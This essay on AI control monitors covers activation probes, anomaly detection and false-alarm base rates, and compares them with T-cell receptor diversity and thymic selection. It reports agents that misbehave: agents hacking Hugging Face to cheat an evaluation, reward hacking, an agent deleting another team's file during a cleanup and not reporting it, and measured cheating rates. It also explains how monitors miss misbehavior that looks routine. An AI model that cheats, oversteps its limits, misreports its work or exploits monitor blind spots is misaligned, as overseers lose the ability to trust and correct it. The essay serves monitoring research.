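# Detecting novel AI misbehavior with varied internal monitors and few false alarms: what the immune system teaches

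## The monitoring problem and why false alarms limit it

AI control is the branch of AI safety that covers safeguards meant to remain effective even if a model works against its developers. It allows for the possibility that safety training, which aims to make a model behave well, has failed, perhaps without anyone noticing. Developers can run a model in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), block certain actions, and monitor what the model does. OpenAI combines all three with alignment work, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

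A monitor is a system that scores an AI model's behavior or internal state and can raise an alarm. Monitors increasingly watch agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks, running commands and editing files, mostly with no person watching. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for a way to cheat on an evaluation. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) calls this an unusually stark case of a growing problem. The evaluation group METR investigated the incident and had about 1,300 transcripts to go through, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to help read them, according to *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026). People cannot read agent logs at that volume, so a monitor has to pick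 out the few that a person should see.

### Text and activations

A text monitor is usually a language model instructed to look for misbehavior in another model's transcript. IT Brief Australia reported that in OpenAI's standard internal coding deployments, the input to one such monitor included user, developer and assistant messages, the model's written reasoning, its tool calls and their outputs. A text monitor can compare an action with the task the user set, and it can quote its evidence for a person to check. But it can only detect misbehavior that is visible in the text, and running a large model over every transcript is expensive.

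An internal monitor reads activations, the numbers that a neural network computes at each layer while it processes an input. The simplest kind is an activation probe, a small classifier trained on those numbers. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a cutoff. The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe needs little extra compute and can score every token as the model produces it. Goodfire's researchers found a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, where an agent satisfies a task's checks while violating the task's intent, and then built such probes to detect it.

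A probe's score comes with no explanation, so something else has to look at the transcript before anyone acts on the score. This is one reason to use probes together with monitors that read transcripts. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system with activation probes as the bottom layer. Above them are a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and, at the top, a human response.

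### Known misbehavior and unusual behavior

Developers must also decide what to train a monitor on, whether it reads text or activations. They can collect examples of misbehavior and train a classifier to tell them from benign work, or they can collect only normal behavior and build an anomaly detector that flags departures from it.

Computer security researchers have faced this choice for decades. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, used "policy detection" to mean deciding in advance which behavior is undesirable and looking for it. Anomaly detection treats whatever is unusual for a particular user or machine as suspect. It goes back at least to a 1980 report by James P. Anderson, who proposed finding people using someone else's account by looking for sessions at odd hours or abnormal volumes of data access.

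A classifier trained on known misbehavior tends to miss kinds that do not resemble its examples. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this on text monitors in *AutoMonitor-Bench*. They trained a small open language model on 153,581 labeled samples, in which the misbehavior was of known and fairly easily produced kinds, and measured how well it recognized subtler and unfamiliar kinds. The gains were largely limited to misbehavior similar to the training data and did not carry over reliably to new strategies. Examples of specification gaming, in which a model exploits a loophole in how someone set or scored the task, were the hardest to collect because it is difficult to anticipate which loopholes a model will find. More laboratory testing can help only partly if, as Sheahan (2026) argues for OpenAI in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, some failures arise only once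 models are exposed to the full range of real use.

Broadening the classifier would be equivalent to loosening an attack pattern in intrusion detection so that it covers more variations. Axelsson pointed out that this immediately raises the risk of false alarms.

An anomaly detector needs no examples of misbehavior, so in principle it can detect kinds that nobody has imagined. But it may also flag harmless behavior that is merely unusual, such as an agent's first task in an unfamiliar programming language, and it can miss misbehavior that looks routine. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a case of routine-looking misbehavior from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on leading models. An agent assigned to free space in a shared build cache, a store of compiled files, deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team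 was still using, then finished without filing a report. Cleanup tasks normally involve deleting large files, so a detector that had learned only what cleanups look like could easily give this one a low anomaly score.

### The error rates

A monitor's detection rate is the share of misbehaving cases it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of benign cases it flags. Both depend on the threshold, the score above which the monitor flags a case. Lowering the threshold catches more misbehavior but also flags more benign cases. If a monitor flags everything, both rates are 100%. Yang and colleagues ran 22 language models as monitors and found this trade-off between missed misbehavior and false alarms in most of them.

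The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUROC) summarizes it as one number, the chance that the detector scores a random bad case above a random benign one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

AUROC averages a monitor's detection rate over all false positive rates. This is convenient because it requires no choice of threshold, but it can make a monitor look better than it is, because the average includes false positive rates, such as 30%, that no developer could accept. If the scores of benign and misbehaving cases follow bell curves of the same width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 catches 50% of misbehavior at a false positive rate of 1%, but only about 8% at a false positive rate of 0.01%. Which of these figures matters depends on how rare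 misbehavior is.

### The base-rate problem

If a developer's agents carry out 1,000,000 tasks and misbehave in 1 of every 10,000, there are 100 bad tasks and 999,900 benign ones. A monitor with an 80% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate raises 80 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so under 1% of its alarms are real. This monitor has an AUROC of nearly 0.99 if its scores follow the bell curves above. Reviewing the false alarms at ten minutes each would take almost 1,700 hours, and ten minutes is optimistic for a long agent transcript.

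Catching more of the bad tasks hardly helps, because a monitor that caught all 100 would still raise 9,999 false alarms, and 99% of its alarms would be false. Cutting the false positive rate tenfold, to 0.1%, raises the share of real alarms to about 7%. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate must fall to roughly 0.008%, or one false alarm in 12,500 benign tasks.

The general rule is Bayes' theorem. Write *b* for the base rate (the share of all tasks that involve misbehavior), *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false positive rate. Then

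share of alarms that are real = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

or, as odds, *b*/(1 − *b*) multiplied by *d*/*f*. The detection rate cannot exceed 1, so going from 80% to perfection improves the odds by only a quarter. The false positive rate has room to fall by a factor of a hundred or a thousand, and when misbehavior is rare nearly all the available improvement lies there.

Axelsson made this argument for intrusion detection, using the example of a small computer installation that produces 1,000,000 audit records a day. There are two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting about ten records, so about 20 records in a million are evidence of an attack. Even a detector that flags all 20 needs a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. With a more realistic detection rate of 70% and the same false positive rate, about 58% of the alarms are genuine. Axelsson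 doubted that any existing approach could get its false alarms that low while still catching most attacks, and concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detection system.

That conclusion is partly about how people respond to false alarms. Axelsson believed that a security officer who kept finding nothing behind the alarms would soon learn to ignore all of them, even if there were few enough to investigate. This was a judgment, not an experimental result, but it is hard to dispute at 125 false alarms for each real one. A high false positive rate therefore also reduces detection in practice, because real alarms get ignored along with the false ones.

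Test results can make this problem hard to see. AutoMonitor-Bench pairs each of its 1,505 misbehaving samples with a benign one, which is sensible for comparing monitors but sets the base rate of misbehavior at 50%. On that mix, the monitor in the example would raise about 1,204 true alarms and 15 false ones, so it would appear very accurate. False alarms can be a problem even when detection is excellent. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* covers a study in which AI models caught about 98% of the reward hacking in agent logs but raised 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches.

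### How often agents misbehave

The base rate of 1 in 10,000 is an assumption, and the true rate is uncertain. In December 2026 Gray Swan published the share of runs in which agents cheated, averaged over 25 test scenarios. Cheating here means interfering with the task's scoring, meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or overstepping limits the agent should have respected. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and, according to Faisal, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%.

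The same calculation gives very different results for those two extremes. The figures below assume a monitor with an 80% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate, run over 1,000,000 tasks.

| Base rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 800 | 9,990 | 7.4% |
| 0.8% (lowest in Gray Swan's tests) | 6,400 | 9,920 | 39% |
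| 62.8% (highest in Gray Swan's tests) | 502,400 | 3,720 | 99% |

Gray Swan's researchers write the scenarios themselves, so their results don't show that agents cheat on most of their real work. If agents did, false alarms would be a minor nuisance. Cheating on a task is also a much broader category than deliberate sabotage of the developer, which is the main concern of AI control and presumably far rarer. For serious misbehavior, the low base rates in the table seem the right ones to plan for.

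Counts from other sources vary as widely. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 1,518 traces of models attempting offensive cybersecurity tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of the passes under baseline conditions. Two earlier audits that Kouremetis cites found cheating in 0.3% of logs and in 3.4% of successful traces. The three figures have different denominators, so they are not strictly comparable, but that difference doesn't explain the whole hundredfold spread. Instructions also affect cheating. In Kouremetis's tests, the tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% with no warning to 8.5% with the harshest warning.

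All such numbers are circular, because someone has to detect misbehavior to count it. NIST, the US standards agency and the source of the 0.3% figure, cautions that its cheating figures show what its transcript analysis tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI has also acknowledged that it cannot yet confidently measure how much its monitoring misses on open-ended real traffic. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) partly avoids this problem by embedding detectable exploits in coding tasks, so that an automatic check can show whether an agent used one. This gives a trustworthy count for the planted exploits, but not for those nobody thought to plant.

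### The immune comparison

The immune system faces a similar problem. Each T cell, a kind of white blood cell, carries a receptor, a surface protein that binds only certain molecules, called antigens. The body makes these receptors at random and in enormous variety, so some will fit germs it has never met. Others will fit the body's own molecules, called self. Most of what a T cell encounters is self, so the base rate of threats is low. The body destroys many self-reactive cells before they can do damage. Receptors correspond to detectors, antigens to patterns in a model's behavior or activations, and self to benign work. A developer who copied this scheme would generate a large and varied set of detectors, discard those that react to ordinary tasks, and hope that some of the rest respond to misbehavior nobody has seen before.

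## How the body makes varied receptors and deletes those that attack it

The adaptive immune system has two kinds of white blood cell, T cells and B cells, and both make their receptors at random. T cells mature in the thymus, an organ in the chest, and either kill infected cells or help other immune cells respond. B cells mature in the bone marrow and, after activation, release copies of their receptors as antibodies. The human genome has on the order of 10,000 protein-coding genes, far too few for each receptor to have its own. Instead, each new cell assembles its receptor genes from a small stock of DNA segments, with random changes where the segments meet (Altan-Bonnet, Mora and Walczak, 2019, *Quantitative Immunology for Physicists*).

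### Assembling a receptor

A T-cell receptor has two protein chains, alpha and beta, and each has a variable part that touches the antigen. For the beta chain, the genome stores this part as three groups of alternative segments, V (variable), D (diversity) and J (joining). The alpha chain has only V and J segments. Immunologists call the assembly process V(D)J recombination. In a beta chain it works like this:

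1. Enzymes cut the DNA beside one D segment and one J segment and remove everything between them.
2. Each cut end closes into a hairpin. Another enzyme opens the hairpin, often off-center, which leaves a few extra nucleotides (the letters of DNA).
3. Enzymes trim some nucleotides from the ends and add others in a mostly random order, with no template to copy.
4. Repair enzymes join the two ends.
5. The same steps attach a V segment to the new DJ unit.

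The cell then builds an alpha chain in the same way from one V and one J segment, and the two chains pair up.

Many attempts fail because cells read genes three nucleotides at a time, and if the random changes shift the reading frame, everything after the joint is garbled. The cell can then rearrange its other copy of the chromosome, but if that also fails, the cell dies.

Antibodies also have two kinds of chain, a heavy one with V, D and J segments and a light one with only V and J. *Modelling the Diversity of the Immune System* (Beauchemin, 2002) counts 51 V, 27 D and 6 J segments for the human heavy chain, which makes 8,262 combinations. The light chain has 320 combinations, so choosing segments and pairing chains can produce about 2.6 million different antibodies.

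That is a small part of the total. Most of the variety comes from random additions and deletions at the joints, according to Altan-Bonnet and colleagues. These changes affect what the receptor binds because they fall in the loop that makes much of the contact with the antigen. They add enough variety to make up for a missing segment. *T-cell receptor structures and predictive models reveal comparable alpha and beta chain* (Quast, Abanades and colleagues, 2025) reports that this loop is as structurally diverse in alpha chains as in beta chains, even though alpha chains have no D segment.

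### How many receptors there are

The number of possible beta chains alone exceeds 10³⁹, which is more than all humans have ever produced. But recombination is heavily biased, and the probabilities of different sequences span more than 20 orders of magnitude. A better measure of diversity is Shannon entropy, which measures how unpredictable the outcome of a random process is. For the amino acid sequences of complete human T-cell receptors, it is about 55 bits, the same as for an even choice among 3.6 × 10¹⁶ receptors. Even the most likely receptors are rare. *Genesis of the αβ T-cell receptor* (Dupic, Marcou and colleagues, 2019) puts the probability of generating any particular pair of chains below one in a trillion.

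The biases are almost the same in everyone, so different people independently make some of the same chains. In data from 658 people, a classifier that used only a beta chain's generation probability could predict with over 95% accuracy whether more than ten of them would share it. Random generation therefore covers the possible receptors unevenly, making some often and others hardly ever.

The number of distinct T cell receptors in one person is hard to estimate. *How many different clonotypes do immune repertoires contain?* (Mora and Walczak, 2019) reviews the attempts. A person has about 300 billion T cells, but many share a receptor because they descend from the same cell. An early count by Arstila and colleagues found about a million beta chains, each paired with roughly 25 alpha chains, or 25 million receptors. Qi and colleagues later estimated 200 million beta chains among naive T cells,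 which have not yet responded to an antigen. A more recent analysis, which allows for noise in the sequencing counts, gave between 100 million and 1 billion. Theoretical models in which naive cells rarely divide give 10 to 100 billion.

The estimates disagree because a typical blood sample contains only about a million T cells, so even a clone (a family of cells with the same receptor) of 100,000 cells will often be absent from it. Mora and Walczak simulated three repertoires containing between 700,000 and 16 billion clones and drew a million cells from each. The samples looked much alike, and a standard statistical estimator underestimated the true number of clones by up to a thousandfold. Mora and Walczak also point out that protection depends more on how many different antigens the receptors can recognize between them than on the number of sequences.

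### Cross-reactivity and coverage

A T cell recognizes fragments of proteins, not whole germs. Cells break proteins into peptides, which are short chains of amino acids, and display them on their surface in the groove of MHC molecules. The T cell's receptor binds the peptide and the MHC molecule together. Yates (2014), in *Theories and Quantification of Thymic Selection*, calculates that a class I MHC molecule could display any of about 10 billion peptides, assuming that it can hold 2% of all possible peptides nine amino acids long. A mouse has only about 50 million naive T cells that recognize peptides on class I molecules, so if each recognized a single peptide, nearly all peptides would go unnoticed.

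Receptors overcome this by being cross-reactive, meaning each one recognizes many peptides. Mason estimated that a T cell responds to between 1 million and 10 million peptides of this length, or between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 of those a class I molecule could display. Ishizuka and colleagues measured this more directly with peptide libraries and found about one in 30,000. Altan-Bonnet and colleagues give a range of one in 10,000 to one in a million.

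Write *p* for the probability that a receptor recognizes a random peptide, and suppose that there are *R* receptors, independent of one another. One receptor misses the peptide with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ᴿ. So the chance that at least one responds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴿ

which is very close to 1 − e⁻ᵖᴿ when *p* is small. If each receptor recognizes one peptide in 100,000, then 100,000 receptors cover 63% of peptides, 300,000 cover 95% and 500,000 cover 99.3%. Additional receptors contribute less and less because more of what they recognize already has a match. Only the product *pR* matters, so receptors half as broad can do the same job if there are twice as many.

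The formula doesn't depend on which peptide arrives, so random receptors can protect against a germ that didn't exist when the body made them. But the formula assumes that receptors recognize peptides independently of one another. If many receptors recognize the same peptides, the real coverage is lower than calculated.

Peptides also have to reach the cell surface. Each type of MHC molecule can hold only about 1% of peptides, and a person has about six types of class I, so roughly 94% of a germ's peptides never appear on the surface. But if a germ has 100 peptides and each has an independent 6% chance of appearing, the probability that at least one appears is over 99%.

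### Selection in the thymus

New T cells go through two rounds of selection in the thymus, both based on how their receptors bind self peptides held by MHC molecules.

Positive selection removes cells whose receptors cannot bind any of these combinations even weakly. Such a receptor probably can't bind the body's MHC molecules at all, so it would be useless against germs too. A cell that gets no binding signal dies, although there is evidence that it can replace its alpha chain and test the new receptor before then. According to Yates, 75% to 80% of cells fail at this stage.

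Negative selection removes developing T cells that bind a self peptide too strongly. To protect the whole body, the thymus has to display proteins that are normally made only elsewhere, such as insulin from the pancreas. Medullary thymic epithelial cells, in the inner region of the thymus, do this with the help of AIRE (the autoimmune regulator), a protein that switches on genes from other tissues. *Influence of correlated antigen presentation on T-cell negative selection in the thymus* (Banerjee and Chapman, 2018) cites a single-cell study suggesting that about 20,000 genes are active there, nearly all the protein-coding genes. A developing T cell stays in contact with one of these epithelial cells for about half an hour, during which up to 2,000 copies of its receptor meet displayed peptides. A strong enough signal kills the T cell. Deletion is incomplete because no T cell meets every self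 peptide before it leaves the thymus.

Most studies find that 20% to 50% of the cells that pass positive selection also survive negative selection. Overall, 5% or fewer survive both. A young adult mouse's thymus releases 1 to 3 million T cells a day, about 3% of the number that enter selection. Most cells die because their receptors don't work, not because they react to the body's own molecules.

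Sequencing data also show that selection favors receptors with certain general biochemical features, which are much the same in everyone, and tends to keep sequences that recombination was already likely to produce. The effects of negative selection are harder to see because it removes scattered individual receptors, leaving a repertoire that Altan-Bonnet and colleagues compare to a golf course with many holes.

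### Editing and mutation in B cells

B cells go through a similar test in the bone marrow, but a B cell that reacts to self can often repair its receptor through a process called receptor editing. It restarts recombination and joins an unused V segment to an unused J segment to make a new light chain. The heavy chain stays the same, but the new combination may bind different antigens. If the new receptor still reacts to self, the cell can repeat the process until it runs out of usable segments. If editing fails, the cell dies or stops responding. Altan-Bonnet and colleagues cite recent estimates that 25% to 45% of B cells pass negative selection.

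Once the surviving cells are in circulation, the response to a germ follows what the immunologist Macfarlane Burnet called clonal selection. In Burnet's theory, each cell has one type of receptor, binding an antigen makes the cell multiply, and its descendants inherit the receptor. Cells that recognize self are removed beforehand. The antigen selects among existing receptors and has no effect on how they are made. Experiments have largely supported the theory, but some cells have more than one type of receptor. Dupic and colleagues estimate that about 35% of T cells express two different alpha chains.

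In B cells, this response is also a second source of variety. As activated B cells multiply, they mutate the variable parts of their receptor genes at a rate of nearly one in 1,000 nucleotides per division, about 100,000 times the normal rate. The variable parts of the two chains total around 600 nucleotides, so Beauchemin calculates an average of one mutation every one or two divisions. Cells whose receptors now bind the antigen better go on multiplying, and repeated rounds of mutation and selection produce antibodies that bind far more tightly than the originals. V(D)J recombination provides a broad range of receptors before the body meets an antigen, and mutation then refines those that prove useful.

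A receptor that passed the test for self-reactivity can fail it after a mutation. T-cell receptors do not appear to mutate extensively, and Beauchemin notes that this keeps a T cell's specificity as it was when the thymus tested it. For the same reason, a developer who retrains detectors after checking them on benign work would need to check them again.

Clonal selection also leaves memory cells, which respond faster if the same germ returns. Qi and colleagues estimated about 1.5 million different beta chains among memory T cells of one major type, compared with about 200 million among naive cells. So the body has a fairly narrow set of receptors for threats it has met and a much broader set for threats it hasn't. This resembles using classifiers for known misbehavior together with detectors for new kinds.

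### How specific a receptor should be

A receptor with a high *p* recognizes more germs, but it is also more likely to recognize something in the body and so to have its cell killed by negative selection. One can calculate the *p* that best balances the two.

Let *N* be the number of self peptides, and assume that the thymus tests every receptor against all of them. A receptor recognizes a given foreign peptide with probability *p* and avoids all *N* self peptides with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ. It is useful against that foreign peptide only if it does both, so the chance that a newly made receptor is useful is

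*p*(1 − *p*)ᴺ

The derivative with respect to *p* is (1 − *p*)ᴺ⁻¹ × (1 − (*N* + 1)*p*), which equals zero at *p* = 1/(*N* + 1). Lowering *p* lets more receptors survive but makes each less likely to recognize a given peptide, and raising *p* does the reverse. At the optimum, a receptor recognizes on average about one peptide in a set the size of self, and the fraction of receptors that survive, (1 − *p*)ᴺ, is close to 1/e, or about 37%.

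Yates credits this version of the argument to Mason. De Boer and Perelson (1993), in *How Diverse Should the Immune System Be?*, had already made it for a whole repertoire. If the body makes *M* receptors, the number left after deletion is *R* = *M*(1 − *p*)ᴺ. A foreign peptide escapes all of these with probability *E* = (1 − *p*)ᴿ. For small *p*, solving for *M* gives

*M* = ln(1/*E*) × eᵖᴺ / *p*

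This is smallest at *p* = 1/*N*, where the number of surviving receptors is *N* × ln(1/*E*). The best *p* is practically the same whether evolution minimized the number of receptors for a given level of protection or maximized protection for a given number of receptors.

The table shows what happens with 100,000 self peptides if the surviving receptors have to cover 99% of foreign ones.

| Breadth of each receptor (*p*) | Share that survive deletion | Survivors needed | Receptors the body must make |
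|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 99% | 46 million | 47 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 90% | 4.6 million | 5.1 million |
| 1 in 100,000 (the optimum) | 37% | 460,000 | 1.25 million |
| 3 in 100,000 | 5% | 150,000 | 3.1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.005% | 46,000 | 1 billion |

Making receptors too broad is much worse than making them too narrow. If they are ten times too narrow, four times as many are needed as at the optimal breadth, compared with about 800 times as many if they are ten times too broad. This is because the survival rate falls exponentially with breadth, while the benefit grows only in proportion to it. When the right breadth is uncertain, it is therefore safer to err on the narrow side.

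The formula does not include the number of foreign peptides. De Boer and Perelson concluded that the diversity of the immune system reflects how many self antigens (*N*) it has to avoid, not how many foreign ones it protects against. Raising coverage from 99% to 99.99% only doubles the number of receptors needed. Doubling *N* also doubles that number, because the best receptors are then half as broad. In monitoring, *N* would correspond to the number of distinct kinds of benign work. An agent that does one narrow job could have a few broad detectors, while a general-purpose agent would need many specific ones.

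Percus, Percus and Perelson (1993), in *Predicting the Size of the T-Cell Receptor and Antibody Combining Region*, approached the problem differently. As Beauchemin sets out their calculation, they looked for the *p* that gives a random repertoire the best chance of recognizing every one of *F* foreign antigens and none of *N* self antigens. The answer is approximately

*p* = (1/*R*) × ln(1 + *F*/*N*)

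Here the best *p* depends mostly on the number of receptors, because *F* and *N* affect it only logarithmically. With 10 million receptors, 10¹⁶ foreign antigens and a million self antigens, the best *p* is 2.3 in a million, compared with an observed value of 13 in a million. This result gives an estimate of about 15 amino acids for the size of a receptor's binding region. Yates notes that researchers have since found that T-cell recognition involves substantially fewer of the peptide's amino acids.

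The formula of Percus and colleagues has no deletion step. At the optimum, any given self antigen has only a one in 10 billion chance of going unrecognized, so the chance that all one million go unrecognized is 10 to the power of minus 10 million. A random repertoire broad enough to recognize nearly everything foreign will also recognize nearly everything in the body, unless something removes the self-reactive receptors.

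### How well the theory fits

The predicted breadth is at least plausible. Altan-Bonnet and colleagues estimate that human proteins contain about 10 million peptides, that each MHC molecule can hold 1% of them, and that each class has six such molecules. This gives *N* = 600,000 and a best *p* of about 1.7 in a million, which is within the measured range. But that range spans a factor of 100, so this is a weak test.

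The prediction that 37% of cells survive negative selection also falls within the usual estimates of 20% to 50% in the thymus. This agreement is less meaningful than it looks because other estimates differ widely. Banerjee and Chapman cite one of only 5%, and Yates mentions another of 90% for one type of T cell.

Moreover, evolution may have had little reason to find the exact optimum, because an animal with enough receptors can respond to pathogens across a wide range of breadths. *How Specific Should Immunological Memory Be?* (Borghans, Noest and De Boer, 1999) considers an animal that makes 10 billion different receptors, has 100,000 self peptides and meets 100 pathogens in its life. If the body tests its receptors against every self peptide, the paper's equations give the animal a better than 90% chance of responding to all 100 pathogens at any *p* between about 1 in 1.5 billion and 1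 in 8,000.

The repertoire is clearly much larger than predicted. For B cells, De Boer and Perelson's assumptions imply 50,000 to 500,000 different receptors, but current estimates are around a billion. T-cell estimates are also far above the prediction. The theory gives the smallest repertoire that would suffice, so a larger one doesn't contradict it, but the need to avoid reacting to self can't fully explain a repertoire thousands of times larger than the minimum.

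### What the derivation assumes

The derivation gives every receptor the same breadth. Real receptors vary widely in breadth. Banerjee and Chapman simulated 200,000 random receptors and found that most recognized over 1% of peptides, a few recognized fewer than one in 1,000, and about 12% recognized none. The absolute figures are much higher than laboratory measurements, so the spread is more informative. When breadth varies, the body deletes mainly the broadest receptors, so the survivors are narrower on average than the receptors it made.

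It also assumes a fixed threshold, so that the binding strength that kills a cell in the thymus is the same as the one that later activates surviving cells. Scherer and colleagues, whose work Yates reviews, modeled T cells that instead raise or lower their activation threshold according to their strongest reaction to self. The model removes only cells whose threshold ends up so high that they would never respond. Adjusting thresholds gave a better chance of responding to a pathogen than deletion did, particularly when there were few receptors compared with the number of self peptides. The advantage disappeared when there were many receptors, as there probably are in mice and humans. An AI developer presumably has too few detectors for the advantage to disappear, since there might be hundreds or thousands of them and a far greater variety of benign tasks. Adjusting each detector's threshold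 may therefore work better than discarding the detectors that react to benign tasks.

A more serious assumption is that the body tests receptors against every self peptide. Borghans and colleagues worked out what happens when it doesn't. If a T cell recognizes both a pathogen and a self peptide that the thymus failed to display, an infection can activate the cell and cause it to attack healthy tissue. The chance that a given receptor does this is roughly *p*² times the number of untested self peptides, so narrower receptors reduce the danger faster than they reduce protection. In their example, the body again makes 10 billion receptors but fails to test them against 20% of 100,000 self peptides. The best *p* is then near one in a billion, about 10,000 times smaller than under complete testing. It depends mainly on the number of receptors, since each one might attack healthy tissue, and hardly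 at all on the number of self peptides, which undercuts the main conclusion of the simpler theory. Developers can't test detectors on every kind of benign work either, which is another reason to prefer narrow detectors.

Finally, the derivation treats foreign peptides as random, with no tendency to resemble self. *Degenerate T-cell Recognition of Peptides on MHC Molecules Creates Large Holes* (Calis, de Boer and Keşmir, 2012) compared human peptides with those from 174 species of bacteria and 1,000 viral proteomes (the full set of proteins each virus makes). Only 0.2% of the foreign peptides displayed on MHC molecules were identical to a displayed human one. But because receptors are cross-reactive, the paper estimates that T cells can't tell about a third of the displayed foreign peptides from self. Negative selection removes the receptors that would have recognized these peptides, and making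 more receptors at random doesn't help, because the thymus deletes the new ones too. Monitors selected in the same way would miss misbehavior that looks like routine work, such as deleting another team's file during a cleanup task.

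## Why deletion is incomplete and what restrains the cells that escape

The simplest formulas for the best receptor breadth assume that the thymus tests each T cell against every self peptide, but there isn't time for that. A T cell spends four to five days in the thymus and meets about 500 antigen-presenting cells, which display peptides for T cells to bind. *Quorum sensing allows T cells to discriminate between self and nonself* (Butler, Kardar and Chakraborty, 2013), as described in *Towards a quantitative theory of tolerance* (Mora and Walczak, 2023), estimates how many self peptides a T cell encounters in that time. Broad receptors are unlikely to survive many tests, so the breadth of the surviving receptors indicates how many tests they passed. Working backwards from measurements in mice gives about 7,000 peptides. Mammals have roughly 20,000 genes with 300 peptides each, and MHC molecules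 display 1% to 5% of those peptides, so a T cell meets only 2% to 10% of the self peptides on display.

The premise of this estimate has some support. In experiments and in the model of *The influence of T cell development on pathogen specificity and autoreactivity* (2011), receptors selected against many self peptides were very specific, while those selected against only one were more cross-reactive. The figure of 7,000 is less certain. Wortel, Keşmir and colleagues cite estimates from 1,000 to 100,000 in *Is T Cell Negative Selection a Learning Algorithm?* (2020), but even the highest is at most a tenth of the number of possible self peptides.

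Testing on so small a sample would leave most self-reactive cells alive. In the simple theory, a receptor of optimal breadth recognizes one self peptide on average. If T cells have such receptors and each cell meets a random 5% of self peptides, deletion removes about 5% of the cells, and 61% of the survivors still react to at least one self peptide. The thymus removes far more than 5%, which suggests that real receptors are broader. But in the same model, broader receptors would leave an even larger share of the survivors self-reactive.

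### Self-reactive cells in healthy people

Deletion leaves some self-reactive T cells alive. Immunologists long believed that it removed nearly all of them. Much of the evidence came from mice engineered so that most of their T cells carried the same self-reactive receptor, and the thymus did kill these cells in large numbers. *Clonal Deletion Prunes, but does not Eliminate Self-Specific αβ CD8+ T Lymphocytes* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) counted self-reactive T cells in the blood of ordinary people using tetramers, which are labeled clusters of four MHC molecules that all hold the same peptide and stick to T cells that recognize it.

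They first counted CD8 T cells, the kind that kills infected cells, that recognized peptides from viruses the donors had probably never encountered, such as HIV and bird flu. Between one in 100,000 and one in a million CD8 cells recognized each peptide. For four peptides from the body's own proteins, the range was one in 10,000 to one in a million. Deletion had apparently made little difference to the number of cells that recognized the body's own peptides, although different peptides might have started with different numbers of matching cells.

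A second comparison avoided that problem by using a peptide from a protein encoded on the Y chromosome, which is self for men and foreign for women. On average, one in 200,000 CD8 cells recognized the peptide in nine men, compared with one in 68,000 in seven women. So deletion removed about two thirds of these cells and left an average man with roughly a million of them. Laboratory-grown clones of the men's cells killed male cells about as efficiently as clones of the women's cells did, so the survivors were not just weak binders.

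Yu and colleagues suggest that the engineered mice were misleading because their receptors came from T cells that responded unusually well to the antigen. The engineered cells also displayed their receptors earlier in development than normal cells do, and in greater numbers. The total number of self-reactive cells that survive is harder to estimate because it depends on how strong a reaction must be to count. *CD8+ T cell self-tolerance permits responsiveness but limits tissue damage* cites a proposal that up to 4% of CD8 T cells outside the thymus in mice are self-specific, well below the 61% in the calculation above, which counts every reaction.

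The T cells that recognize some proteins may not be deleted at all. Legoux, Lim and colleagues (2015), in *CD4+ T Cell Tolerance to Tissue-Restricted Self Antigens ...*, studied CD4 T cells, most of which help other immune cells, and found that those specific for self antigens present only in particular tissues had escaped deletion entirely.

Strict deletion should also leave a mark on receptor sequences. Camaglia, Ryvkin and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying changes in the T cell receptor repertoire during thymic development*, looked for this mark in three mice. They sequenced receptors from dying cells in the thymus and from mature cells in the spleen, then trained classifiers to tell the two groups apart. A single receptor was only a weak clue, but combining the predictions for 30 receptors from the same group raised the AUROC for one type of cell above 0.85. If the 30 predictions are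 independent and the scores follow bell curves, this corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.57 for one receptor, slightly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

This failure is weaker evidence of incomplete deletion than the direct counts. Some of the dying cells may have died from handling, but that can't fully explain the failure, because the classifiers also struggled to tell individual CD4 and CD8 receptors apart, and those cells are easy to sort correctly. The study also analyzed the two chains of each receptor separately, although both affect what it binds. And if deletion removes scattered receptors, a classifier might need far more data to learn which ones.

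Yu and colleagues argue that the body benefits from keeping self-reactive cells, because removing them all would create blind spots that pathogens could exploit. To test this, they made 20 versions of a hepatitis C peptide, each with a different amino acid at one central position. Blood donors had T cells for all 20, including a variant that other researchers had proposed as a blind spot. The test covered only one position in one peptide, but it suggests that complete deletion would leave larger gaps in coverage than the real immune system has. It also suggests that the estimate by Calis and colleagues, that T cells can't distinguish a third of foreign peptides from self, may overstate the gaps.

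### Whether a sample of self can stand for the rest

Incomplete testing would matter less if self peptides had something in common that foreign ones lacked. Receptors that didn't react to the few thousand self peptides they were tested on would then tend not to react to the others either. In machine learning, this is called generalization. Wortel and colleagues investigated when it can happen, starting with the easier problem of telling English from other languages.

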